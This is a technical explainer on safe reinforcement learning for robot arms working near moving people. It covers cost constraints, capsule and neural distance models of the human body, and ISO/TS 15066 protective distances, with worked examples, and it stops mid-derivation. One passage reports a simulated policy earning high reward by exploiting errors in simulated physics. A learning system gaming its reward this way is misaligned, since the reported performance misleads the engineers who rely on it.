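# Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Around Moving People

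## Why robot learning near people is hard to make safe

Safe robot reinforcement learning is the study of how a robot can learn a task by trial and error without injuring anyone or breaking anything. The problem is hardest when a person is in the workspace. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a typical case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*. A TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with arms, has to deliver a cup of water, upright, to a point on a table. It also has to avoid the moving arm of someone at the table who is looking at a phone and reaches across for an orange.

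In reinforcement learning, no engineer writes out the motion. At each moment the situation has a *state* $s$: the robot's joint angles, the target for the cup, the person's posture. The robot takes an *action* $a$, for example a speed for each joint, and then receives a *reward* $r$, a number that scores the result. In the cup task the reward drops with the distance to the target, with the tilt of the cup and with large commands. The *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to an action (more exactly, to a probability for each action). One attempt, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit, is an *episode*. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected total reward over an episode,

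$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little under 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The robot has to learn which actions score well by trying some whose results it doesn't know. This is called *exploration*, and it usually means adding randomness to the actions. In the experiments in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022), a simulated six-joint arm sits on a workbench, and a simulated person, animated from recorded human motion, walks up to the bench and works with a wrench. Up to five times a second, the arm gets a new target for every joint, at most 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) from the joint's current position. The reward is 0 for reaching the goal and −1 otherwise, and an episode ends at the goal, at a collision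 or after 100 steps. For the first 5,000 steps, the algorithm draws actions at random. At a fifth of a second per step, the arm moves at random near a person for about a quarter of an hour. The full run lasts up to 600,000 steps, or about 33 hours.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat occasional harmful actions as a natural consequence of learning by trial and error. *Safe exploration* means trying new actions during learning without breaking the safety constraints. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for learning research, says that random exploration should not damage the robot. Either the robot's design or the algorithm has to ensure this, but a sturdier design does not protect a person beside the robot.

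### What the robot controls and what it doesn't

Liu and colleagues split the state into two parts, $s = (q, x)$. The controllable part $q$ holds what the robot's own commands change, mainly its joint angles. The uncontrollable part $x$ holds the rest, here the person's pose. A *safety constraint* is a condition $c(q, x) \le 0$ that must hold at every moment. The simplest one keeps a distance:

$$c(q, x) = \delta - d(q, x) \le 0,$$

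where $d$ is the shortest distance between robot and person and $\delta$ is the required margin. (Computing $d$ for a moving human body is a problem of its own.)

Put a shelf in place of the person and $x$ never changes, so a robot that stops in a safe position stays safe. With a person this fails. The constraint value changes at the rate

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\partial c}{\partial q}\,\dot q + \frac{\partial c}{\partial x}\,\dot x,$$

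and stopping the robot removes only the first term. Take a margin of 10 cm and a hand 50 cm from a motionless gripper. If the hand comes in at 2 m/s, the top speed that Thumm and Althoff assume for human joints, it crosses the margin after 0.2 seconds. That is a single decision step of their learner.

The robot can respond only through the first term, by getting out of the way. In *SERoCS* (2018), a person wearing a helmet with tracking markers approached an idle robot arm without noticing the danger. The arm moved up to preserve a 20 cm margin, then returned to its resting position. This works as long as the arm is fast enough and has somewhere to go. But satisfying the constraint now doesn't ensure that a safe action will exist ten steps later. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by the developers of an earlier version of the cup robot's safety method, gives the example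 of prey that avoid each predator at every step and still end up trapped by the group.

Thumm and Althoff have their arm stop instead. When its goals were random, about 10% of episodes ended with the simulated person walking into the stationary robot. The simulated person follows a recording and can't react. They class these collisions as safe. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) call this standard *passive safety*, meaning that collisions happen only when a moving obstacle runs into a stopped robot. They note that a robot can meet the standard even if it stops where the obstacle has no way to avoid a crash. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) ask what a correctly behaving, stationary robot could do at all about a person who suddenly runs into it.

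No robot can guarantee on its own that it will keep a set distance from a person. The designer has to weaken the constraint, for example by requiring only that the robot be at rest before any contact, or make assumptions about how the person moves. Thumm and Althoff do both.

### Limits on the average and limits at every step

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a different kind of constraint. It adds a cost $C$ for unsafe events and limits the expected total:

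$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le b.$$

Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, everything else has a cost of 0, and the budget $b$ is 0.01. Without discounting, a policy can hit the person in one episode out of a hundred and still satisfy the constraint. Over 6,000 episodes, the length of Thumm and Althoff's training run, that allows 60 collisions. Discounting loosens the constraint further, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision at step 100 counts only about 0.37 as much as one at the start.

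The alternative is to require $C(s_t, a_t) \le w$ at every step, for a fixed limit $w$. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only once the glass is on a stable surface. Whether letting go is acceptable depends on the state at that moment, regardless of how safe earlier episodes were. The same is true of the movement of an arm that is about to hit someone's elbow.

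*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways to define a safety constraint, some of which are easy to misread. One limits the *expected* cost separately at each step. Because this averages over many runs, a robot can meet the limit despite a rare collision at step 40, provided that step 40 goes well in enough other runs. Another limits the probability of entering any unsafe state during an episode, which makes the accepted risk explicit but is difficult to optimise directly. Only the formulations that require the limit to hold at every step *with probability 1* rule out occasional violations.

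Near people, a safety constraint that holds at every step with probability 1 is preferable to one that holds on average, because safe deliveries don't make up for one that injures someone. Thumm and Althoff argue that even a very low chance of collision is often unacceptable near people. Average-cost constraints are popular because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so ordinary learning algorithms need little change. Zhao and colleagues note that methods that enforce limits at every step throughout training tend to explore more cautiously, and that many need more prior knowledge. Even a guarantee with probability 1 holds only within a model of how the person can move. If the person could move arbitrarily fast, no policy would satisfy the distance constraint.

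### Why a collision penalty isn't enough

A simpler method, subtracting a large number from the reward whenever the robot hits someone, has no effect until the robot has hit someone or come close to it. More generally, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that without prior knowledge, a learner that has no model of its surroundings won't avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one.

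"Trial without Error" tested whether a penalty alone would eventually stop an agent from causing catastrophes. It used Atari games in which certain events counted as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle in Pong too near the bottom of the screen. A human first blocked all catastrophic actions. One version of the agent then continued with only a penalty, which in Pong was larger than any reward it could earn in an episode. Its rate of catastrophes became low but didn't appear to approach zero. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot how bad the mistake was and had to repeat it from time to time to relearn this. When a classifier trained on the human's decisions kept blocking catastrophic actions instead, the agent had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 without oversight to 0.0001 with the classifier.

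These are old experiments with game-playing agents, and the forgetting may be specific to the algorithms of the time. But the first argument applies to any agent that learns about collisions by colliding.

Ray and colleagues add that nobody can check in advance which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. For example, if the penalty is 1 for each step and 1,000 for a collision, a shortcut past the person's elbow that saves 10 steps raises the agent's average reward as long as it causes a collision less than once in a hundred tries. A bigger penalty lowers that threshold, but the agent may learn nothing if the penalty is too severe. In one simulated set-up, Thumm and Althoff gave their unprotected learner a high collision penalty and training didn't improve, though they don't report the figures.

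Designers can reduce the problem by penalising closeness as well as contact, so that the robot also learns from near misses. They can also train in simulation, where collisions hurt nobody. Liu and colleagues did so partly because learning from scratch would take an impractical amount of robot time, someone would have to reset the scene after every episode, and random commands may be bad for the motors. But safety then depends on the accuracy of the simulator. In early experiments for *The Open Ant*, a policy earned high rewards by exploiting errors in the simulated physics, and the physical robot could not reproduce the behaviour. People are harder to simulate than motors, and Ray and colleagues expect this difficulty to lead to more training in the real world.

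*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains physical robots and relies on hand-written geometric rules to keep exploration safe. It describes the alternatives, cost limits and safety shields (which filter out dangerous actions), as ways to protect hardware from collisions. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduces a legged robot's falls during training, but so far only in simulation. The paper states that the method does not replace emergency stops or human supervision.

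### How a person differs from a fixed obstacle

A person is an *articulated obstacle*, made of parts joined at moving joints, so its shape changes as well as its position. The torso can stay still while a hand sweeps across half the table. Finding the distance $d$ therefore takes a lot of computation, and the changing shape also affects the information the policy receives. Thumm and Althoff's learner receives the positions of the wrists and head relative to the gripper, but not those of the elbows.

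The robot doesn't know the person's intentions either. The hand going for the orange may stop halfway or swerve towards the phone. A worse problem for a learning robot is that the person reacts to it. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) describes pedestrians and robots that plan around each other and signal each other to move aside. The motion of $x$ then depends on the policy, which changes throughout training, and a recording of someone who ignores the robot can't capture that dependence. Liu and colleagues, who trained with such a recording, expect a real person to usually try to avoid the robot. That would probably help, though someone can also dodge into the robot's path. Even recent safeguards for learned arm policies often don't address this problem. For example, the probabilistic guarantee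 in *X-Safe* (2026) is for quasi-static environments, where the surroundings barely move.

Another difficulty is that injury depends on which body part the robot hits. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checked a factory robot against collision-energy limits of 0.49 joules for the hands, 1.30 to 1.50 for the arms and 1.60 for the torso. A single limit for all contact is therefore too strict for some body parts or too lax for others. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) also warns that measured force is not direct evidence about human injury.

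### What to ask of a safety claim

A claim that a learning robot is safe around people can refer to different guarantees, such as "no contact", "no contact while the robot is moving", "no harmful contact" or "contact in fewer than 1% of episodes". A robot can meet one of these and violate another, so the first step in assessing the claim is to establish which guarantee it refers to.

A safety guarantee also depends on its assumptions. A mathematical proof covers every possible run of a model, but Mitsch and colleagues stress that it can't show whether the model is realistic. Physical tests happen in the real world but cover only the cases someone tried. Assumptions about equipment matter as much as assumptions about people. The cup robot's method needs a controller that follows commands closely. It also needs near-perfect perception, which in practice meant motion capture, a set of cameras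 that measure body movement precisely.

Finally, Zhao and colleagues sort the field by whether a method guarantees safety during training or only afterwards. Some methods produce a policy that is guaranteed to be safe only once learning has converged, while others require every intermediate policy to be safe. For a robot that trains in simulation and then works beside people with its policy frozen, safety after training can be enough, provided that the guarantee still holds in the real world. A robot that keeps learning on the job needs to be safe after every update.

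## Modelling a moving human body as a distance constraint

To keep a robot arm 10 cm away from a person, a controller needs the distance $d(q, x)$ between them and the robot joint movements that would increase it. Cameras can locate the person's joints, such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists, but the distance and the movements have to be computed. Software fits a body model around the person's joints, computes the distance from the robot to the modelled body, and differentiates that distance with respect to the robot's joint angles. It must repeat these steps at every control step because the person may have moved.

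The standard tool is the *signed distance field*, a function that gives the distance from any point in space to a surface and is negative inside it. For a body that fills the region $A$, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) defines it as

$$\mathrm{sd}_A(p) = \mathrm{dist}(p, A) - \mathrm{dist}(p, \mathbb{R}^3 \setminus A).$$

At a point $p$ outside the body, the second term is zero and the value is the distance to the nearest point of the body. Inside the body, the first term is zero and the value is minus the depth. *Fast and Safe Trajectory Optimization for Mobile Manipulators* (2026) lists what a planner gets from such a field: the zero level marks the surface, the value is the clearance, and the gradient points toward increasing clearance. *PoseShield* (2026), which works on self-intersecting body models, notes that the gradient has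 length 1 wherever the closest point is unique. Moving a point 1 cm along the gradient therefore adds about 1 cm of clearance.

### Capsules

The simplest body model puts a *capsule*, a cylinder with half-spheres at both ends, around each limb. Two endpoints and a radius define each capsule. *Safe Human-to-Humanoid Motion Imitation Using Control Barrier Functions* (Cai, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's skeleton, captured by a single camera, to place seven capsules: torso, upper arms, forearms and thighs. It models the robot with seven more and updates them from the robot's joint angles.

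The gap between two capsules is the shortest distance between their central line segments, minus both radii. Let one segment start at $a_0$ and run along the vector $u$, and let the other start at $b_0$ and run along $v$. Points on them are $a_0 + su$ and $b_0 + tv$, with $s$ and $t$ between 0 and 1. *One-shot Adaptation of Humanoid Whole-body Motion with Walking Priors* (2025) finds the closest pair by setting the derivatives of the squared distance to zero, which gives two linear equations. With $w = a_0 - b_0$ they are

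$$(u \cdot u)\,s - (u \cdot v)\,t = -u \cdot w, \qquad -(u \cdot v)\,s + (v \cdot v)\,t = v \cdot w.$$

For example, suppose a forearm of radius 5 runs from the elbow at $(0, 0, 0)$ to the wrist at $(25, 0, 0)$, with all lengths in centimetres. A robot link of radius 7 runs from $(37, -20, 16)$ to $(37, 20, 16)$, above the forearm and beyond the wrist. Then $u = (25, 0, 0)$, $v = (0, 40, 0)$ and $w = (-37, 20, -16)$. The segments are perpendicular, so $u \cdot v = 0$ and the equations separate, giving $s = 925/625 = 1.48$ and $t = 800/1600 = 0.5$.

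But $s = 1.48$ lies 12 cm beyond the wrist, where the segment ends, so the program has to clamp $s$ to 1. (If the segments weren't perpendicular, it would then have to recompute $t$ as well.) The closest points are the wrist and the middle of the link, at $(37, 0, 16)$, and the distance between them is $\sqrt{12^2 + 16^2} = 20$ cm. Subtracting the radii leaves a gap of 8 cm. With a required margin of 5 cm, the constraint value is $5 - 8 = -3$, so the robot satisfies the constraint.

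The capsule in this example stops at the wrist, so it leaves out the hand. If the fingers point straight ahead and reach 18 cm past the wrist, a capsule of the same radius that extends to the fingertips passes directly under the link. The distance between the segments drops to 16 cm, the gap drops to 4 cm, and the constraint value becomes $+1$, a violation. The choice of capsules can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the arithmetic. The seven-capsule body model in Cai and colleagues' system has no separate capsule for the hands, the head or the lower legs.

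### Why the checks multiply

A robot with $n$ capsules and a person with $m$ capsules make $nm$ pairs, each of which needs a distance check. With seven capsules each, there are 49 pairs. Splitting every capsule in two for a closer fit raises the number to 196. The work grows quadratically if both models are refined and linearly if only one is.

Cai and colleagues compared capsules with spheres. In a worst-case setting, their capsule model produced 72 constraints, a sphere model produced 705, and a finer sphere model produced 1,988, because it takes many spheres to cover one long limb. Running the capsule model on a graphics processor gave the best overall result, with short solving times and few constraints.

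Predicting the person's motion multiplies the number of distance checks further, because each step of the forecast needs its own. *Digital-Twin Evaluation for Proactive Human-Robot Collision Avoidance via Prediction-Guided A-RRT** (2025) computes a risk score by summing over points on the robot, capsules on the person and steps of a forecast, which covers one second in ten steps. With, say, 100 robot points and 15 limb capsules, a single score would require 15,000 distances. Each distance is quick to compute, but a planner may need a new score for every candidate path.

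### The SMPL body model

Real limbs taper, and a torso is wider than it is deep. Animators and computer-vision researchers usually describe the body with *SMPL* (the Skinned Multi-Person Linear model), which computes a complete surface mesh from two short lists of numbers. The shape parameters $\beta$ describe a person's build, and the pose parameters $\theta$ describe how the joints bend. The standard version has 72 pose parameters, three of which rotate the whole body. Researchers fit models of this kind to large collections of body scans, so the surface also deforms plausibly as the joints move.

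SMPL is useful to a robot because its parameters can come from a recording. In the cup task, Liu and colleagues recorded a person with motion capture and converted the roughly 18,000 data points to SMPL parameters.

However, the distance to a mesh is slow to compute. Mihajlovic, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VolumetricSMPL* that intersection tests on meshes are slow and that usable gradients are hard to obtain from them. A neural network can learn the distance to the SMPL surface instead.

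### A learned distance field for the whole body

The cup robot uses a network of this kind called ReDSDF. *Regularized Deep Signed Distance Fields for Reactive Motion Generation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, and Zhang's master's thesis, *Learning Geometric Constraints for Safe Robot Interactions* (2022), adds many of the numbers.

The network takes a query point $p$, given relative to the person's pelvis, and the person's pose $x$, and outputs the distance from $p$ to the body. Zhang uses 63 of the 72 SMPL pose numbers, leaving out the six for the hands and those for the rotation of the whole body, which a change of coordinates can handle. The network does not take the shape parameters $\beta$ as input, so it gives the same distance for a slim person and a broad one in the same pose.

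The network has five hidden layers of 512 units each. A side branch of 32 units, attached to the second layer, computes two further quantities, $\alpha$ and $\rho$. The distance combines the network's own estimate $f$ with the plain distance to the pelvis $p_c$:

$$d(p, x) = (1 - \sigma)\, f(p, x) + \sigma\, \lVert p - p_c \rVert, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\lVert p - p_c \rVert - \rho)}}.$$

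Here $\rho$ is the distance at which the formula switches from $f$ to the pelvis distance, and $\alpha$ controls how abruptly it switches. The design limits $\rho$ to between 0.5 and 1.5 m. With $\rho = 1$ and $\alpha = 6$, for example, $\sigma$ is 0.05 at 0.5 m from the pelvis and 0.998 at 2 m.

Far from the body, the model switches to the distance to the pelvis because networks extrapolate badly. Training points lie near the body, and further away an unconstrained network can output almost anything. Zhang's plots show that one earlier method, ECoMaNN, stretches the field unnaturally along the hands. Another, DeepSDF, caps its output, so it can't distinguish between distant points. From far enough away, a person is roughly a point, so the distance to the pelvis is a reasonable substitute for the network's output.

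The formula errs in the unsafe direction, though, because the pelvis is inside the body and so is always farther away than the body's surface. If someone's outstretched hand reaches 0.8 m from the pelvis and the query point is 2 m from the pelvis along the same line, the true distance is 1.2 m, but the formula gives about 2 m. This error is harmless for a robot that only has to keep a 10 cm margin, but a method that sets speed according to distance would need to correct for it.

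#### Training and accuracy

Liu and colleagues built their training data from 10,000 poses in AMASS, a large collection of recorded human movement in SMPL form. For each pose, they took points on the mesh and moved copies of them inwards and outwards along the *normal*, the outward direction at each point. The example distances in Zhang's thesis range from 10 cm inside the surface to 50 cm outside, and most are close to the surface. Each copy is labelled with the distance it was moved. A copy that moves outwards from the armpit may end up nearer to the arm than to its starting point, which would make its label wrong. The method discards such copies and gives more weight to the remaining copies from the same starting point. This leaves about 80,000 points per pose, or 800 million in total.

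Training minimises the sum, over these points, of

$$\omega\,(\bar d - d)^2 + \lVert D \bar n \rVert^2 + \lVert N \nabla_p d \rVert^2 + \gamma \rho^2.$$

The first term is the squared distance error with weight $\omega$, where $\bar d$ is the true distance. In the middle terms, $D$ keeps only the part of the true normal $\bar n$ that is perpendicular to the predicted gradient, and $N$ keeps only the part of the predicted gradient that is perpendicular to $\bar n$, so both vanish when the two align. These terms matter for control because a robot that follows a wrong gradient moves the wrong way even if the distance is right. The last term, with $\gamma = 0.02$, is a regularization that favours a small $\rho$, so that the formula switches to the pelvis distance as early as the data allow. Without it, Zhang writes, the transition moves very far out and the network overfits.

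Training the human model took just over three days. On AMASS movements not used for training, the root-mean-square error was 0.00499, or about 5 mm. Zhang reports 5.9 mm for DeepSDF and 8.3 mm for ECoMaNN on a human mesh. The gain over DeepSDF is therefore small close to the body.

An average error of 5 mm is impressive for a body with 63 pose parameters, but it isn't a safety bound. If 99 points in 100 were exact and the last was off by 5 cm, the root-mean-square error would also be 5 mm. Zhang also measured the error against the SMPL surface, not a person. Camera error adds to this, and a separate literature covers its failure rates.

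Liu and colleagues computed distances for 132 points in 3.27 milliseconds on a 2020-era consumer graphics card, compared with 5.79 milliseconds for a sphere model that needed 288 distance queries. Zhang reports 2.56 milliseconds for 124 points. Both network timings are for a model of the robot's own body, which the arms used to avoid hitting each other. The human network has the same hidden layers and more inputs, so it should take about as long. Either time is fast enough for a controller running at 30 or 60 steps a second. During learning, computing distances at 3 milliseconds a step adds about 1.7 hours over 2 million steps. Liu and colleagues warn that computation can become a problem when several such networks run at once, for example one each for the person, the table and the robot.

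### From distance to constraint

A distance field gives the distance from a point, and a robot arm is not a point. The cup robot's developers therefore choose points $p_i$ on the arm, whose positions follow from the joint angles $q$, and impose one constraint for each:

$$c_i(q, x) = \delta_i - d(p_i(q), x) \le 0.$$

The tasks with a table and a shelf use nine points along the moving arm. Between two points, the arm can be closer to the person than at either of them. A true distance field changes by at most 1 cm for each centimetre of movement, so if the points are 20 cm apart on a straight link, the middle can be up to 10 cm closer to the person than either point, and $\delta_i$ has to cover that difference. Zhang proposes wrapping the arm in spheres of radius $r_i$ and querying the field at their centres, which changes the constraint to $\delta_i + r_i - d(p_i(q), x) \le 0$. If the spheres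 leave no gaps, this covers the whole arm with fewer queries.

The robot changes $d$ only by moving $p_i$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_q c_i = -\,\nabla_p d(p_i, x)^\top J_i(q), \qquad J_i(q) = \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial q}.$$

The *Jacobian* matrix $J_i$ describes how far the point moves for a small turn of each joint. In the forearm example (with the capsule that ends at the wrist), the direction from the wrist to the nearest point on the link is $(12, 0, 16)/20 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Suppose one joint lifts that point straight up by 0.5 m per radian. Turning this joint increases the distance by $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ m per radian, so a turn of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) adds roughly 4 cm. A joint that slides the link along its own length does not increase the distance at first.

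With the person's own movement included, the rate of change given earlier becomes

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = -\,\nabla_p d^\top J_i\, \dot q \;-\; \nabla_x d^\top\, \dot x.$$

The vector $\dot x$ is the person's own velocity, which includes how fast each joint bends and how fast the whole body walks or turns. If the wrist in the example moves forwards at 1 m/s, the gap initially shrinks at 0.6 m/s even though the robot stands still. The spare 3 cm is gone after about 0.06 seconds, or two steps of a 30 Hz controller. Just to keep the gap constant at the start, the joint mentioned above would have to turn at 1.5 radians per second.

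Cai and colleagues omit this term and treat the human capsules as fixed during each control step, as does Zhang's thesis. At 30 steps a second, a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 6.7 cm in one step, about two thirds of a 10 cm margin. The later version by Liu and colleagues adds the velocity term before using the derivative to restrict the robot's actions. But the controller then needs an estimate of $\dot x$, and velocity estimates are noisy. If a measured wrist position jitters by 1 cm between two frames at 30 frames a second, the wrist appears to move at 0.3 m/s.

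Even with correct derivatives, a distance constraint applies only to the current moment. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that it does not account for how fast the robot is moving or how quickly it can brake. An arm that is 12 cm from someone's shoulder and approaching at 1 m/s satisfies a 10 cm margin, but it may already be too late for it to stop in time.

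### Capsules or a learned field

Learned distance fields fit the body more tightly than capsules do, and ReDSDF reproduces details as fine as fingers and ears. If a torso is 36 cm wide and 22 cm deep, a capsule along the spine needs a radius of at least 18 cm, which puts its surface 7 cm in front of the chest. That gap could matter when a robot hands someone a cup, but it hardly matters for an arm that has to stay half a metre away.

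The published speed comparison is of limited use for judging capsules, because the slower method used spheres. One capsule pair takes a few dozen arithmetic operations, while one query of a network with five layers of 512 units takes about a million. A few dozen capsule pairs should therefore take much less computation than a hundred network queries, and they don't need a graphics processor. The network's advantage is that its computation per query stays the same however complicated the body is.

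The learned field's greatest advantage was smoothness. In 1,000 simulated trials, Liu and colleagues had a two-armed robot reach for targets without hitting itself, and measured jerkiness as the sum of squared joint accelerations. When both controllers prioritised the task, jerkiness was about 12 with the learned field and 812 with spheres. Spheres make the motion jerkier because the direction of avoidance jumps whenever a different sphere becomes the closest. At the same settings, there were 7 collisions with the field and 49 with the spheres. With more cautious settings, neither method had any collisions, but the success rate was 73% with the field and 38% with the spheres.

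Capsules have the same weakness in a milder form, since the direction can jump from forearm to upper arm. The exact distance to a real body has it too. *Unifying Complementarity Constraints and Control Barrier Functions for Safe Whole-Body Robot Control* (2025) notes that the distance to a non-convex shape is smooth only almost everywhere, but doesn't consider this a limitation in practice. A network smooths out these jumps. Six spheres per arm is also a coarse model, and a good capsule model would probably have done better. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues tested capsules against a learned field.

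The strongest reason to use capsules is that an engineer can prove they enclose the body. Thumm and Althoff assume that the sensors measure every joint position to within a known error $\varepsilon$. Every point on the true line between a limb's two joints is then within $\varepsilon$ of the measured line, so a capsule with radius $r + \varepsilon$ contains the limb if no part of the limb is more than $r" from the true line. The capsules can also grow with time to cover everywhere a limb could reach, which worst-case proofs rely on. The equivalent for a learned field would be a bound on its error over all points and poses, in a space of 66 dimensions, and Zhang's average over test data doesn't provide one.

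So a system that has to guarantee separation should check the robot's distance to capsules (or another shape with a provable fit), while a learned field is better suited to steering. A robot can use both.

### Distance models of 2025 and 2026

VolumetricSMPL takes the body's shape parameters as well as its pose, which fixes the most obvious gap in ReDSDF. It divides the body into parts and gives each a small network, with layers of 64 units, whose weights depend on the part's current shape. The distance to the body is the smallest distance to any part. Mihajlovic and colleagues report that the model runs about ten times faster than COAP, an earlier volumetric body model, and needs a sixth of the memory. COAP could fill a 24-gigabyte graphics card with five bodies and 15,000 query points.

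Far from the body, VolumetricSMPL uses the distance to padded boxes around the parts. As long as each box encloses its part, this underestimates the true distance, which is the safer error for a robot and the opposite of what happens in ReDSDF. The padding is only 12.5%, so a robot that keeps 10 cm away would mostly respond to the boxes and rarely use the detailed networks. Mihajlovic and colleagues tested the model on graphics and vision tasks, such as reconstructing people from images, not on robot control.

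Other recent work instead learns a distance field for the robot, whose shape the engineers know exactly. *Physics-Informed Eikonal Caging for Whole-Arm Manipulation Planning* (2026) samples points on an object of any shape, looks up each point's distance in the robot's field and takes the smallest. The same method would work with points on a person. *Neural Configuration-Space Barriers for Manipulation Planning and Control* (2025) measures distance in radians, as the smallest joint movement that would bring the robot into contact with a given point. The gradient of this distance gives the joint movement that avoids the point, without a Jacobian.

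### Clothing, carried objects and hidden limbs

All the body models above, including skeletons and SMPL parameters, leave out clothing and held tools. A loose sleeve can hang several centimetres below the arm, and a wrench can extend 20 cm beyond the hand, which is twice the margin in many of these experiments. A designer can enlarge the capsule radius to allow for work clothes, and can add a capsule for a tool they know about.

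A depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view, registers the sleeve and the wrench. *Differentiable Composite Neural Signed Distance Fields for Robot Navigation* (2025) infers a distance field from such images for a mobile robot. With a distance field for the robot's own body, a controller could also check the measured points directly, without a model of the person's body. But a camera sees only the side of an object that faces it, so if someone holds a box in front of their chest, the camera may record the front of the box and miss the hand behind it.

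A body model can only guess the position of a hidden hand. Cai and colleagues smooth their skeleton data with a moving average and reject sudden jumps. This suppresses glitches, but it can also reject a real hand movement that is sudden, and the averaging delays the estimate. With a delay of 0.1 s, a hand moving at 2 m/s is 20 cm from its estimated position. Thumm and Althoff mention light curtains, which detect when someone crosses a line, as an alternative to measuring joint positions. With a light curtain, the robot needs no body model, but it has to move more conservatively because it has less information about where the person is.

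## Safety limits around people and the injury measurements behind them

An experimenter chose the 10 cm margin in the examples so far, but factories take theirs from standards, mainly those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its technical specification for robots that work beside people, ISO/TS 15066 (2016), describes two main ways for a moving robot to share space with a worker. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows or stops so that it never touches a person while moving, which gives a constraint on distance. In *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch someone as long as force and pressure stay below set limits, which gives a constraint on speed.

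### The protective distance

ISO/TS 15066 defines a *protective separation distance*, the shortest distance permitted between a person and any moving part of the robot that could hurt them. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, apply its formula to a real arm:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

- $S_h$ is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes.
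- $S_r$ is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake.
- $S_s$ is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- $C$ is how far a body part can intrude into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The person's speed usually comes from ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machinery. It uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for arm movements at short range.

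Svarny and colleagues' arm moves at up to 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.43 seconds to stop. In those 0.53 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.85 m. The robot covers 0.10 m before braking and about 0.22 m during braking, at an average of 0.5 m/s. The sensor terms are practically zero in this set-up, so

$$S_p = 0.85 + 0.10 + 0.22 = 1.17 \text{ m}.$$

Nearly three quarters of that is the person's own movement. At 2.0 m/s the distance rises to 1.38 m.

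This calculation uses the average braking speed, which Svarny and colleagues acknowledge is less conservative than the specification requires. With the top speed throughout, the distance for a walking person is also 1.38 m. In the cases they list, Svarny and colleagues add 11 to 21 cm for the parts of the body and the robot that extend beyond the tracked points, but nothing for camera error.

A 10 cm margin is too small to serve as a protective distance for an ordinary robot arm. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 10 cm in 0.06 seconds, and the robot would have to detect them and stop within that time.

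*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 m, excluding sensor errors, for a larger arm moving at 5 m/s. This assumes the arm stops within 0.1 seconds and 5 cm. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm, which would raise the total to about 0.44 m.

The required distance also depends on where the system measures from. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a minimum distance of about 0.8 m for a small arm and measures it from the robot's base, so the gripper is much closer than that to the person if the arm stretches towards them. When Svarny and colleagues measure from the base, they add the arm's full reach of 0.8 m to the 1.17 m.

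Slower perception also increases the distance a robot must keep from people. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that this distance has to allow for the safety software's worst-case computing time and for hardware faults. If the robot is moving at 1 m/s and a neural network takes an extra 0.1 seconds to find the person, the distance grows by 26 cm, with 16 cm for the person's movement and 10 cm for the robot's.

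For a learning robot, the constraint from the previous section becomes

$$c = S_p(q, \dot q) - d(q, x) \le 0.$$

The required margin now depends on the robot's speed, so the robot can come closer if it slows down first. But most of the margin remains, because the person keeps walking while the robot reacts.

### Permissible contact

Power and force limiting suits tasks such as handing someone a cup, where a robot that stopped whenever a person came near would get nothing done. The robot has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that sensing a collision and then stopping happens too late to reduce the first force peak much.

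ISO/TS 15066 works out how slow with a model of two masses and a spring. The robot is a mass $m_R$, the body part that it hits is a mass $m_H$, and the soft tissue between them is a spring of stiffness $K$. If they approach each other at relative speed $v$, the tissue compresses until both masses move together. At that moment the spring holds all the energy of their relative motion, and the force $F$ is at its peak:

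$$\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2K}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}.$$

Solving for the speed at which the force just reaches its limit gives

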